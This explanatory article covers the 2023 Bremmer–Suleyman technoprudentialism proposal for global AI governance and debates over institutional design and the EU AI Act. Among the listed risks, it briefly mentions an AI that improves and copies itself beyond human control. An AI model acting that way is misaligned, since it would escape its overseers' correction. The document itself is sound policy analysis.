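# The technoprudential regime: the 2023 proposal to govern AI through a scientific panel, a US–China channel and a stability board

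## What Bremmer and Suleyman proposed in August 2023

Technoprudentialism is an approach to the international governance of artificial intelligence. It takes its name and part of its design from macroprudential regulation, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman introduced the term in *The AI Power Paradox*, published in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* on August 16, 2023. They argued that governments could no longer write the rules for AI alone, because private companies controlled the technology, and that the world needed new institutions that included both governments and companies.

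Bremmer and Suleyman called for at least three overlapping regimes. A scientific panel would establish what AI can do and what dangers it poses, and would advise governments. A channel between the United States and China would try to head off an arms race and slow the spread of the most dangerous systems, using monitoring methods from arms control. A Geotechnology Stability Board would work to prevent AI-related crises and respond to those that occurred. It could order the removal of an extremely dangerous model posted online. Companies would attend the summits and sign the agreements, but states would keep a final veto over policy. Bremmer and Suleyman also expected licensing, safety testing and product registration. Their five guiding principles were that AI governance should be precautionary, agile, inclusive, impermeable and targeted.

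Bremmer and Suleyman modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the United Nations set up to give policymakers regular assessments of climate science, the effects of climate change and possible responses. Its reports give the UN climate negotiations a shared baseline of knowledge. The model for the board was the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together central bankers, finance ministries and supervisors from around the world. The FSB came out of the financial crisis of 2007–08, as the British policy institute Chatham House (2026) recounts. It looks for weak points in the financial system and coordinates what national and international authorities do about them.

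### The authors and the summer of 2023

Bremmer was then president of Eurasia Group, the political-risk consultancy he had founded, and of the news outlet GZERO Media. Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, was running a newer company, Inflection AI. Both had something at stake, since Eurasia Group advises clients on the kind of geopolitical change the article describes, and Inflection was the kind of developer that would gain a role in governing AI. That conflict of interest bears on how to read the case for including companies. But the article also favours constraints on developers. In July 2023 Inflection had joined six other leading developers in making voluntary safety pledges. The article, which mentions Suleyman's connection, welcomes such pledges but considers them no substitute for binding law. Under its proposal, developers would also have to prove their systems safe.

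Governments had just begun to pay attention to AI. In GZERO Media's *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, Bremmer recalled that none of the world leaders he met a year earlier would bring up AI, and that all of them now did. The G7 countries launched the Hiroshima AI process in May 2023 to align their approaches to governing AI. In June, the European Parliament approved its draft of the AI Act, the EU's planned law on the technology, and in July the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global AI watchdog. Bremmer and Suleyman welcomed this activity but found it inadequate. The AI Act was the most ambitious attempt in any jurisdiction, but it would apply in full only from 2026. The United Kingdom's approach was voluntary and lacked means of enforcement. Neither tried to govern AI globally, and Bremmer and Suleyman proposed the three regimes to fill that gap.

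### The AI power paradox

Bremmer and Suleyman argued that AI becomes harder to regulate as it advances, a problem they called the AI power paradox. They based this argument on how AI improves, how it spreads, what people can use it for and who controls it.

AI improves much faster than legislatures act. By Bremmer and Suleyman's figures, the computation used to train the most powerful models had grown tenfold every year for a decade. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, used five billion times the computing power of the leading models ten years before. The two figures roughly agree, since the second implies growth of a little over ninefold a year. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every two years, would have given a 32-fold increase over the same decade. The EU, by contrast, took a decade or more to regulate the internet platforms, and the United States still had not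 finished.

AI is also cheap to copy. A leading laboratory might spend hundreds of millions of dollars developing a large model, but anyone who obtains the finished files can duplicate them for almost nothing. Meta's Llama-1 leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in early 2023. Three years after OpenAI released GPT-3, open-source teams had matched its performance with models less than one-sixtieth of its size. On this point, Bremmer and Suleyman disagreed with people who wanted to copy nuclear arms control wholesale. A government can restrict the chips needed to train a model, but a finished model runs on far fewer chips, and export controls can do little to stop it from spreading. Even a country that regulates strictly is then exposed to whatever the least careful country releases.

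Almost all AI has both civil and military uses. The systems that drive cars can drive tanks, and an application for diagnosing diseases might help someone create one. So a treaty could not ban military AI as a separate category, and every government has civilian reasons to want more of the technology. The United States and China also have strategic reasons. According to the article, each fears the other's lead more than it fears AI itself, and would regard pausing development as unilateral disarmament.

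Finally, companies controlled AI. Outside China, a handful of firms decided what the models could do and who could use them, and only these firms understood most of what they were building. Bremmer calls a world in which technology companies hold powers once reserved for states "technopolar", and he and Suleyman expected AI to entrench that order.

These conditions get worse as AI improves. A more capable model makes existing rules obsolete sooner, gives states more reason to race, and gives companies more bargaining power. By the article's estimate, a cheaper version is probably available to everyone two or three years later. AI could also weaken democracy in some countries, making it harder for them to regulate AI at all.

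The point about company control is the least settled of these. The article allows for two futures, one in which the few large firms keep their lead and another in which a crowd of smaller developers overtakes them, and concludes that the AI revolution happens outside government either way. But the two futures call for different remedies, because ten firms can negotiate and sign agreements in a way that ten thousand anonymous developers can't. Bremmer has since revised this picture. The subtitle of his later *Foreign Affairs* essay, "The Technopolar Paradox", refers to the "frightening fusion" of tech power and state power, and in GZERO Media's *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* he wrote that the trends had accelerated but that reality had turned out messier and more dangerous than anyone imagined. If the two kinds of power are fusing, governments are less helpless than the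 2023 argument supposed, and perhaps also less independent as regulators.

The paradox does not require everything to be new, despite the article's phrase "starting from scratch". Soon after the article came out, Suleyman took a more moderate view at a meeting in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Series on Emerging Technology, U.S. Foreign Policy, and World Order*, saying that existing regulatory regimes could achieve a lot. He distinguished capabilities that add to dangers the law already covers, such as helping an untrained person engineer a virus or a cyberattack, from those that fell under no legal regime he knew of, such as software improving its own code or acting with wide autonomy. He saw no obvious place even to discuss the second group. He also strongly agreed with fellow speaker Helen Toner of Georgetown University that a single agency for all AI problems would never work. The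 case for new institutions looks strongest for the second group and for problems that cross borders, which national agencies cannot settle alone.

### What the term means, and what it borrows from finance

*The AI Power Paradox* gives technoprudentialism the mandate "to identify and mitigate risks to global stability without choking off AI innovation". Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a short brief that accompanied the article, adds that this work must happen before the risks materialize, and it extends the idea to other emerging technologies. The brief also uses "power paradox" in a second sense, for a technology too powerful to govern easily and too beneficial to ban. This is a dilemma rather than a paradox, and it would remain even if AI stopped improving. It is the reason the mandate protects innovation, but the urgency comes from the original paradox.

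The comparison with finance depends on the distinction between microprudential regulation, which concerns the soundness of individual firms, and macroprudential regulation, which concerns the stability of the system they form. An example shows why the first is not enough. Suppose a bank holds $100 million of bonds, funded by $90 million of deposits and $10 million of its owners' money, and the regulator wants the owners' money to equal at least a tenth of the bank's holdings. If bond prices fall by 2 percent, the bonds are worth $98 million and the owners' share falls to $8 million. To get back to a tenth, the bank sells $18 million of bonds and uses the proceeds to pay off deposits. When only one bank does this, it is prudent and barely affects bond prices.

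If every bank holds the same bonds and sells in the same week, the price drops again, say by 5 percent. The bank's remaining $80 million of bonds are now worth $76 million, its owners' share is down to $4 million, and it has to sell nearly half of what it has left, as does every other bank. Each bank has followed the rule, but together they have crashed the market. A microprudential supervisor checking the banks one at a time would find nothing wrong. A macroprudential supervisor would have asked beforehand how many banks held the same bonds, and might have made them build up larger capital cushions in good years.

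The comparison with financial crises fits the US–China race, in which each side speeds up for its own safety and both end up less safe. It fits less well with the danger that Bremmer and Suleyman return to most often, a single "breakout" model from the worst-governed country or company. A fire sale happens when too many firms do the same thing, so coordination among the biggest firms helps a great deal. A breakout model needs only one careless or malicious actor, so preventing it requires a regime that covers every country and company, which is much harder to achieve.

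The range of risks is also wide. Bremmer and Suleyman listed misinformation, surveillance, new weapons, mass unemployment, accidental military escalation and, more speculatively, an AI that improves and copies itself beyond human control. In his GZERO Media summary of the article, Bremmer said he saw human misuse of AI tools as the real catastrophic threat, but thought the ranking hardly mattered because so little was known that one should prepare for the worst anyway. That is a reasonable argument for precaution, but it leaves a stability board with a much less clearly defined subject than the financial system.

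Eurasia Group described macroprudential governance as largely above normal politics and geopolitics because everyone recognizes its importance as a public good, and proposed that AI governance should work the same way. GZERO Media explained that the United States, China and Europe quarrel but still work together in bodies like the FSB and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) because they would all suffer if global finance broke down. This is the most attractive part of the analogy but also the least secure, since the FSB exists because global finance did break down. Chatham House cites the FSB, along with the nuclear safety norms that followed the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, as evidence that durable regimes rarely come from foresight alone. Technoprudentialism is meant to prevent the sort of catastrophe that, on this record, usually has to happen before states agree to build such a regime.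 Bremmer and Suleyman partly conceded the difficulty when they wrote that few powerful constituencies favored containing AI.

### The companion papers

Four short briefs appeared alongside the article in August 2023, one each on technoprudentialism, the regimes, the principles and the technopolar order. Eurasia Group's *The Geopolitics of AI* (2023) lists them together.

Eurasia Group's *3 Governance Regimes for AI* (2023) is the most useful of them for picturing the institutions. It calls the scientific panel the Intergovernmental Panel on Artificial Intelligence and has the United Nations convene it, where the article had specified only a "global imprimatur". It also makes the largest American and Chinese technology companies co-founders of the arms-control regime. The article mentions Washington, Beijing and a third party to propose and police guardrails, so the companies' role is new.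 It is also bold, because companies did not co-found the Cold War agreements that the brief takes as its precedent.

Eurasia Group's *5 Principles for AI Governance* (2023) gives a reason for each principle. Its *Technopolarity* (2023) argues that effective regulation of AI needs to give the major technology firms a formal role in making the rules. The paper says firms such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Tencent get their power from their control of digital space, where governments have little reach, and from their growing share of the infrastructure on which economies run.

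In October 2023 Bremmer and Suleyman joined five others, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, in a summary proposal for the scientific panel alone. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) narrowed the panel's subject to safety and security and gave it no regulatory power. In December, *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023), an essay in the IMF's magazine, restated the paradox and the five principles but left out the word "technoprudentialism" and the three bodies. Bremmer and Suleyman were more cautious about verification than in August, warning that monitoring AI would be even harder than monitoring nuclear weapons had been thirty years earlier. They were more hopeful about American politics, calling regulation there "a question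 of when, not if".

### Where the authors stood in 2026

Bremmer still supported international oversight in July 2026. In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he argued that neither the technology companies nor the US government could oversee AI alone, and noted that startups already used Chinese models widely because they were cheap and increasingly competitive. He had become more pessimistic. In August, in GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), he discussed why almost nobody was governing AI, and by late September, in GZERO Media's *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* (2026), he saw the United States and China heading for confrontation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reported that the UN's forum on AI was advancing and that corporate leaders were taking part, while China wanted to build alternative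 institutions.

*Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Suleyman, by then running Microsoft AI, released a code of conduct for its models on September 14, 2026. He called on the leading laboratories to coordinate, by which he meant disclosing their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties". The 2023 article had made a related proposal, that regulators should have direct access to key models. Suleyman also named obstacles, starting with the difficulty of finding a third party that everyone would accept as neutral, and would not say whether Microsoft was involved in any upcoming safety pact.

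## Choosing several bodies instead of one agency

The first decision in building a technoprudential regime is whether to have one international agency for AI or several bodies with separate jobs. In spring 2023, the single agency was the better-known idea. The OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body in the UN system that inspects civilian nuclear sites, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon lent his support. *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Klein and Patrick, 2024), found that the search for a single institution had faded within a year.

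Bremmer and Suleyman propose several bodies but never argue directly against a single agency, so readers have to piece together their case from two parts of the article.

### The argument and its missing step

One of the proposal's principles is that governance should be targeted, because AI is a general-purpose technology that threatens people in many different ways. The best place to intervene may be where companies collect data or where they sell advanced chips. Disinformation calls for different tools than a machine that escapes human control. Some risks need only voluntary guidance, while others need strict enforcement. Bremmer and Suleyman conclude that "a single governance tool is not sufficient", and *The AI power paradox* proposes at least three regimes, each with its own mandate, levers and participants.

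Bremmer and Suleyman also object to nuclear arms control as a model because AI is easy to copy and companies control it. Klein and Patrick contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require a few scarce materials and a programme so large that even a government struggles to hide it. Apart from the most advanced chips, AI spreads easily, and the firms that develop it have little profit motive to slow down. AI also doesn't yet have an equivalent of mutually assured destruction, which eventually pushed Washington and Moscow towards restraint. Bremmer and Suleyman would still use arms-control monitoring on chips and data centres.

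None of this shows that the bodies must be separate. One agency can do several jobs. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, helps countries develop civilian nuclear energy and keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium for members that cannot get fuel elsewhere. The ease of copying AI would be as much of a problem for three bodies as for one. Private companies' control of AI doesn't require separate bodies either, because a single agency can give private groups a seat. At the annual conference of the International Labour Organization (ILO), each country's delegation has two government representatives, one employer representative and one worker representative.

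Bremmer and Suleyman also insist that the world cannot regulate AI "in a patchwork manner", because a single gap would let a dangerous model through. Taken alone, this argument seems to favor one authority, but they respond that each regime would operate universally, with the support of all the major AI players. If the same players must support all three regimes, it becomes less clear why each regime should have different participants.

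A regime's rules can influence countries that don't belong to it. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. This informal body rates countries' laws, and banks reduce their dealings with the countries it blacklists. States that had no part in writing its standards therefore have good reason to follow them. A similar body for AI could have few members and still cover most of the world if companies and investors acted on its ratings.

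### Better reasons for separate bodies

Klein and Patrick make a stronger argument, based on membership. Some tasks need every country, while others work only among a few countries that have the relevant capabilities or can move quickly. Adding 190 other governments to negotiations between the United States and China on chips would be unlikely to make agreement easier. A scientific panel drawn only from those two countries would persuade few others.

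The jobs also have to be done at different speeds. The IPCC takes six or seven years to complete each round of assessment because experts and governments review successive drafts. That is too slow even for assessing AI, and a board dealing with a dangerous model that is no longer contained might have only days to act.

Separating the bodies can also protect the science. Klein and Patrick attribute some of the IPCC's appeal to its neutrality on what countries should do. If one agency both assessed a risk and negotiated the limits on it, every government would have a reason to fight over the assessment to win the negotiation. An independent science department inside the agency would reduce this danger, but only as long as the agency's governing board, which would control the department's budget, did not interfere.

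Finally, one body can survive the failure of another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, point out that a decentralized system fails completely only if all its parts fail at once, whereas the public failure of a flagship agency could discredit later and better attempts. Events since 2023 support this. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, dates the first meeting of the UN's new scientific panel to July 2026. The panel probably would not have met yet if it had been a department of an agency that needed a US–China arms-control agreement to exist.

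The table lists the members, powers and speed that each job requires. The members and powers come from the article and Eurasia Group's brief on the regimes. Neither sets a timetable beyond calling for regular scientific reports, so the speeds are inferred from the work itself.

| Function | Members | Powers | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish facts (scientific panel) | Independent scientists, under a worldwide mandate | Assess AI and its risks, publish, advise; no power to bind | Regular reports, with quick alerts between them |
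| Restrain rivals (US–China channel) | The two governments, a third party to police the guardrails and, in Eurasia Group's version, the largest technology companies | Monitor chips and data centres; set limits by mutual consent | Slow to negotiate, then continuous |
| Respond to crises (stability board) | Technical authorities from many countries, in direct contact with major companies | Find weak points, coordinate regulators, have a dangerous model taken down | Hours or days |

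These rows don't cover every function proposed for international AI institutions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts that Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos sorted 47 proposals for such institutions into seven functions. Besides scientific assessment, enforcement and emergency response, their list includes setting norms, coordinating national policies, conducting joint research and distributing benefits. Bremmer and Suleyman said that other institutions would be necessary, and the board would do some coordinating. But they proposed no body to share the benefits of AI with poorer countries, a task that Klein and Patrick count among the four main functions. That makes it harder to recruit those countries to a regime that is supposed to cover everyone.

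### The case for one institution

Cihon and colleagues drew lessons from the history of other international regimes. They treat centralization as a matter of degree. The World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most of world trade, while hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment. Their main argument for a central institution is its political weight. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with the WTO's rules.

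Environmental bodies have no comparable authority over one another, so one treaty can undermine another. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators wanted to cut. Governments took nearly three decades to amend the protocol to cover these gases.

A single institution is also cheaper to take part in. Each additional forum needs its own secretariat and machine-learning experts, who are scarce, and poorer states and civil-society groups cannot afford to attend every forum.

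Cihon and colleagues counter that large institutions are slow. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs, while the 125 parties to the talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. Agreement on AI looks hard to reach because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and companies know more than governments. A central body may also be brittle once founded; the ILO, for example, had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s.

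The evidence is mixed on whether one agency or several bodies would better resist regulatory capture. Lobbyists can concentrate their efforts on a single agency, but having many forums favours companies rich enough to send people to all of them.

The dilemma most relevant to Bremmer and Suleyman's plan is that an agreement can seldom have both many members and strict rules. Negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement removed most of its legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, and the United States later withdrew anyway. Splitting up the work eases this dilemma for two of the three bodies. The panel can have many members because it binds nobody, and the US–China channel can have strict rules because it has so few members. The stability board still faces the dilemma because it needs the power to have models removed nearly everywhere.

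Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. Historical examples cannot show which form works better, because a strong institution may owe its strength to powerful backers. Cihon and colleagues concede this about the WTO, the IMF and the World Bank, which all had American support. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, adds that preferences on centralization swing back and forth, and that the debate can be a proxy for other political disputes.

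### The case for a regime complex

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with one subject and have no hierarchy among them. The one for climate change includes a framework treaty, the IPCC, several funds and a coalition of cities. Klein and Patrick expect AI governance to develop the same way. They also see an advantage in being able to start without a treaty, because governments can begin with declarations and voluntary codes, some of which may later become law.

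*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a precedent from Elinor Ostrom's studies of water and fisheries, in which public and private bodies governed a shared resource without any one of them in control. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because rival AI laboratories cannot watch one another the way people who share a fishery often can.

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, accepted much of this case but used it to argue against new institutions. They compared a central agency with a "semi-centralized" handful of new AI bodies and with better coordination of existing institutions. Bremmer and Suleyman's plan is semi-centralized. Roberts and colleagues considered such a plan more realistic than a central agency, but warned that each new body would divide authority further. They also thought the institutions it was modeled on had developed in easier times.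 The IAEA opened in 1957 and gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and the IPCC built on decades of cooperation among experts. They preferred to strengthen existing institutions first and create new ones mainly to fill gaps.

Their pessimism has proved only partly right. UN member states have since created a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue on AI, but these bodies only inform and discuss. There has been less support for the parts of the 2023 plan that would constrain anyone. Chesterman reports that governments at the UN's 2024 Summit of the Future were unwilling to build ambitious institutions and even less able to fund them.

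A regime complex for AI has grown up without anyone planning it. *The AI governance regime complex* (Geith, 2026) describes a rapid spread of young and partially overlapping arrangements. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier study by Geith and colleagues counted more than a hundred institutions, concentrated in Europe and only weakly differentiated by function. This is a problem for defenders of layering, whose best argument is that separate bodies do separate jobs. It is less of a problem for Bremmer and Suleyman, who give each body a distinct task.

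*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) makes a more fundamental objection. It argues that the idea of overlapping institutions fits the governance of commercial AI fairly well, but that strategic AI is split between opposed blocs with rival military programmes, intelligence alliances and export controls, and that better institutional design would not repair the split. If this is right, the US–China channel would struggle whether it stood alone or sat inside an agency, and it would be sensible to keep the panel and the board from depending on it.

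### How overlapping bodies fail, and how failure would show

Klein and Patrick acknowledge the faults of regime complexes, and Cihon and colleagues suggest how to watch for them. Observers would check whether the bodies' rules conflict and whether the bodies work together and try to fill gaps. They could survey practitioners, map which institutions cite each other and use language software to find contradictions between texts.

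A gap would show when each body refers an incident to another, or when a known problem goes for years without any body taking responsibility for it. In 2020 Cihon and colleagues identified AI-enabled cyber warfare as a problem that international law did not clearly cover.

Duplicated work is easier to spot, and AI standards already provide an example. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted 117 AI standards from four international organizations by mid-2024, up from 58 in 2022. The organizations had not agreed on definitions of routine terms such as fairness and safety. The number of standards alone is weak evidence of duplication, since different products need different standards. A clearer sign is several committees defining the same term in incompatible ways.

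Forum shopping, or taking an issue to the institution most likely to favor one's position, can do harm or good. Rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialized agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. But campaigners against landmines left a slow forum for a new one, which produced a treaty banning the mines.

The largest recent test is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which describes a push to shape governance outside the UN. China's state news agency stressed that UN Secretary-General Guterres welcomed the organization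 and that Xi Jinping said China was answering the call of the Global South (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

Guey and colleagues interpreted WAICO as competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of the old ones. Of the 15 AI initiatives and institutions they compared, only WAICO and the Chinese declaration that preceded it combined membership open to every state, no test of political values and an agenda that put development first. They wrote before the signing, when WAICO had no record to judge, so they coded it from its plan.

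Joining WAICO does not by itself mean that a country is trying to avoid stricter rules. The UN's advisers found that 118 countries belonged to none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN, while seven belonged to all of them. For some members, WAICO may be their first chance to take part in international AI governance. It would be more worrying if a member cited WAICO's rules to refuse a request from a stability board.

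Without anyone to settle disputes, contradictory rules would stay in force, as happened with hydrofluorocarbons. Under the 2023 plan, a likely place for this is open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bremmer and Suleyman make the stability board responsible for these models, but they also want Washington and Beijing to cooperate on constraining them and stopping their spread. The article provides no way to decide who would prevail if the board ordered the removal of a model that the two governments had agreed to tolerate.

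### Who would coordinate the three

Bremmer and Suleyman expect their regimes to work together, and Eurasia Group's brief says they would do so "in a complementary manner". Neither they nor the brief names a coordinator, though the literature offers several candidates.

The simplest option is a UN office. The UN's advisers proposed a small one in the Secretariat, close to the Secretary-General, to act as "glue" for the scientific panel, the policy dialogue and their other recommendations. It could keep the panel and the board informed about each other's work at little cost, but it could not give orders to the United States and China.

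Roberts and colleagues would rely more on shared expertise, with an expert body developing goals and institutions aligning themselves around them. The UN's advisers had a milder version in mind, in which the panel's reports would inform the policy dialogue much as the IPCC's inform the UN climate conference. This approach needs no chain of command, but the more the panel sets goals for others, the more governments will want to control it, and the less its science will be protected from bargaining.

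As a stopgap, Roberts and colleagues suggest using the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which already produces research on AI policy. Some states regard the OECD as too European, so Roberts and colleagues propose that the more representative G20 delegate projects to it, as the G20 has done with international tax. They doubt that the G20 would agree, partly because China prefers to work through the UN.

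Cihon and colleagues raise the possibility of a framework organization that could add parts over time. Separate trade agreements merged into the WTO in roughly this way, but the process took decades. A framework organization for AI would also bring back the single agency in a looser form.

The remaining option is to write coordination into the founding agreements, through shared incident reports, seats for each body at the others' meetings and a rule for conflicts. This option suits emergencies best, because nobody will have time to convene a coordinator while a dangerous model is spreading. The rule might be, for example, that a removal order from the board stands unless the United States and China both object. Other members would resent that privilege, but without something like it the two countries have little reason to accept the board's authority.

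## Turning the five principles into rules

Bremmer and Suleyman offer their five principles as a guide and leave policymakers to write the AI rules. Regulators cannot enforce a principle such as agility until someone turns it into a duty they can check.

The EU AI Act shows how far one current law goes toward such rules. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, took effect on August 2, 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out one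 way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote its safety chapter. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, get access to models and order corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Precautionary: proving safety before release

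Bremmer and Suleyman call precaution perhaps the most vital principle. They want regulators to prevent harm rather than respond to it afterwards, because some harm from AI could be enormous and permanent. They also want developers and owners to prove that a system is safe "above some reasonable threshold", but they do not specify the threshold. A rule based on this principle would forbid developers from releasing a powerful model until they had shown someone outside the company that its risk was below a stated level.

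A simple calculation shows why it matters whether harm is permanent. Suppose a new model would bring society $10 billion in benefits a year but has a 1 percent chance of containing a dangerous flaw. Testing for a year would find the flaw but forgo that year's $10 billion. If the flaw would do $100 billion of damage before the developer withdrew the model and the damage stopped, the expected loss from immediate release is 1 percent of $100 billion, or $1 billion. Testing costs ten times as much, so it makes sense to release the model and fix any problem later.

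If withdrawing the model doesn't help, perhaps because copies have spread, and the damage continues at $100 billion a year for 50 years, it totals $5 trillion. The expected loss is then $50 billion, five times the cost of testing, so it makes sense to test first, even though the chance of a flaw and the first year's damage are the same as before. Testing is now worth its cost if the chance of a flaw exceeds 0.2 percent, compared with 10 percent when the damage can be stopped. A reasonable threshold therefore can't be the same for every model. In practice, the 1 percent chance of a flaw is the hardest figure to supply, since nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to estimate it.

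Most people are more cautious than this arithmetic requires. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, describes a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble has an expected loss of only $19.80, but most people would rather pay the $20, and they buy insurance for the same reason.

Sunstein still rejects precaution in its strong form, which requires governments to regulate even speculative dangers to people or the environment, however much it costs. He objects that this principle gives no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. A country that gives up nuclear power for fear of an accident may burn more coal. Likewise, a regulator that holds back an AI model because it could help someone make a pathogen might delay a treatment that the model would have found. Strong precaution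 forbids both releasing the model and withholding it. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they feel losses more keenly than forgone gains and pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind.

The objection may not apply to Bremmer and Suleyman, who combine strong and weak forms of precaution. They call "First, do no harm" the credo at the core of technoprudentialism, and it is close to the strongest form of precaution. But they also accept a reasonable threshold and count the loss of AI's benefits as a harm. Sunstein doesn't object to weak versions, which say only that regulators need not wait for certainty. He suggests matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure and still stronger evidence to regulatory controls.

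*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on AI and international law, describes another weak reading, under which the principle justifies restrictions but doesn't require them. A principle that only permits restrictions can't paralyse anyone, but it also gives a reluctant government no reason to act. Bremmer and Suleyman saw a lack of political will as a central problem.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a presumption in favour of regulation that a company can overcome with evidence. American drug regulation already works this way, and few people would call it paralysed. The test can include weighing costs against benefits, provided that the company has to do the weighing. Sachs contrasts this with the American chemicals law of 1976, under which regulators had to prove that a substance posed an unreasonable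 risk before restricting it. Companies had little reason to look for evidence of harm, and decades later there was no basic toxicity data for the vast majority of chemicals in items such as toys and cookware.

That last argument applies well to AI, where developers know far more about their models than governments do. The comparison with drugs is less exact. A drug company can run a clinical trial on a few thousand patients and learn roughly how the drug will affect the next million. No comparable trial can show how a model will behave when millions of people, some of them malicious, use it in ways its developer did not foresee. A developer might therefore be unable to meet a strict burden of proof even if its model was safe, and Sunstein's objection would then apply in practice.

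The EU's rules put much of the burden on the developer. A company that signs the code must define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must add a safety margin to allow for weak tests and failed safeguards. It may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it must justify that finding in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Under Article 55 of the Act, a company that follows neither the code nor an official European standard must show that it complies in some other adequate way. Companies can also contest the presumption that their models are dangerous, as Sachs would want. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it meets the criteria.

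But companies set their own tiers and decide what counts as acceptable. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release and restrict its access to the market. Developers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, however. A good test of the precautionary principle is whether anyone outside a company has ever delayed a release because the proof of safety was inadequate.

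### Agile: rules that can change

Bremmer and Suleyman fear that public institutions will become too rigid to keep up with AI. They do not want regulators to copy Silicon Valley's habit of moving fast and breaking things, but in their December 2023 essay they also rejected policymaking that prizes stability and predictability. That rejection seems too strong, because a company is more likely to invest in safety if it knows which rules it will face in two years.

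Lawmakers have several familiar ways to make rules easier to change. They can require a rule to be reviewed or to lapse by a set date. They can write the lasting duties into law and let an expert body set the technical details, which it can revise much faster than a legislature can. They can also allow emergency changes, preferably ones that expire unless lawmakers confirm them.

The EU's definition of a powerful model shows why the details need to be separate. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might exceed the threshold within a few years.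 The Commission can update the figure, so the law can stay current even if the original number becomes outdated.

The same experts asked for regular reviews of the chapter, such as every two years, with immediate emergency updates only in very rare cases. Companies that sign the code must reassess their own safety frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks no longer work. If training computation kept growing tenfold a year, the rate Bremmer and Suleyman cited in 2023, it would increase a hundredfold in the two years between reviews of the chapter.

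Flexible rules give companies less legal certainty, as the EU's AI Act has recently shown. Its rules for many high-risk uses of AI, such as software that sorts job applications, were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), published four days before that date, reported that an amending law had moved the deadline to December 2, 2027. AI systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028, according to the National Law Review, while the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Companies that prepared for the original date spent money earlier than they needed to, while those that bet on a delay were better off, so both have less reason to prepare early for the next deadline.

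The European Commission defended its staged approach as a way to learn from experience, and said that consultations in 2025 had revealed problems in carrying out the Act. That is a fair reason to postpone a rule, but it has little to do with keeping up with technology. An observer could judge a regime's agility by measuring the months between the first credible evidence of a new risk and a rule that deals with it, and by checking whether revisions ever make the rules stricter. If revisions only loosen or delay rules, the flexibility is probably benefiting companies more than the public.

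### Inclusive: who takes part

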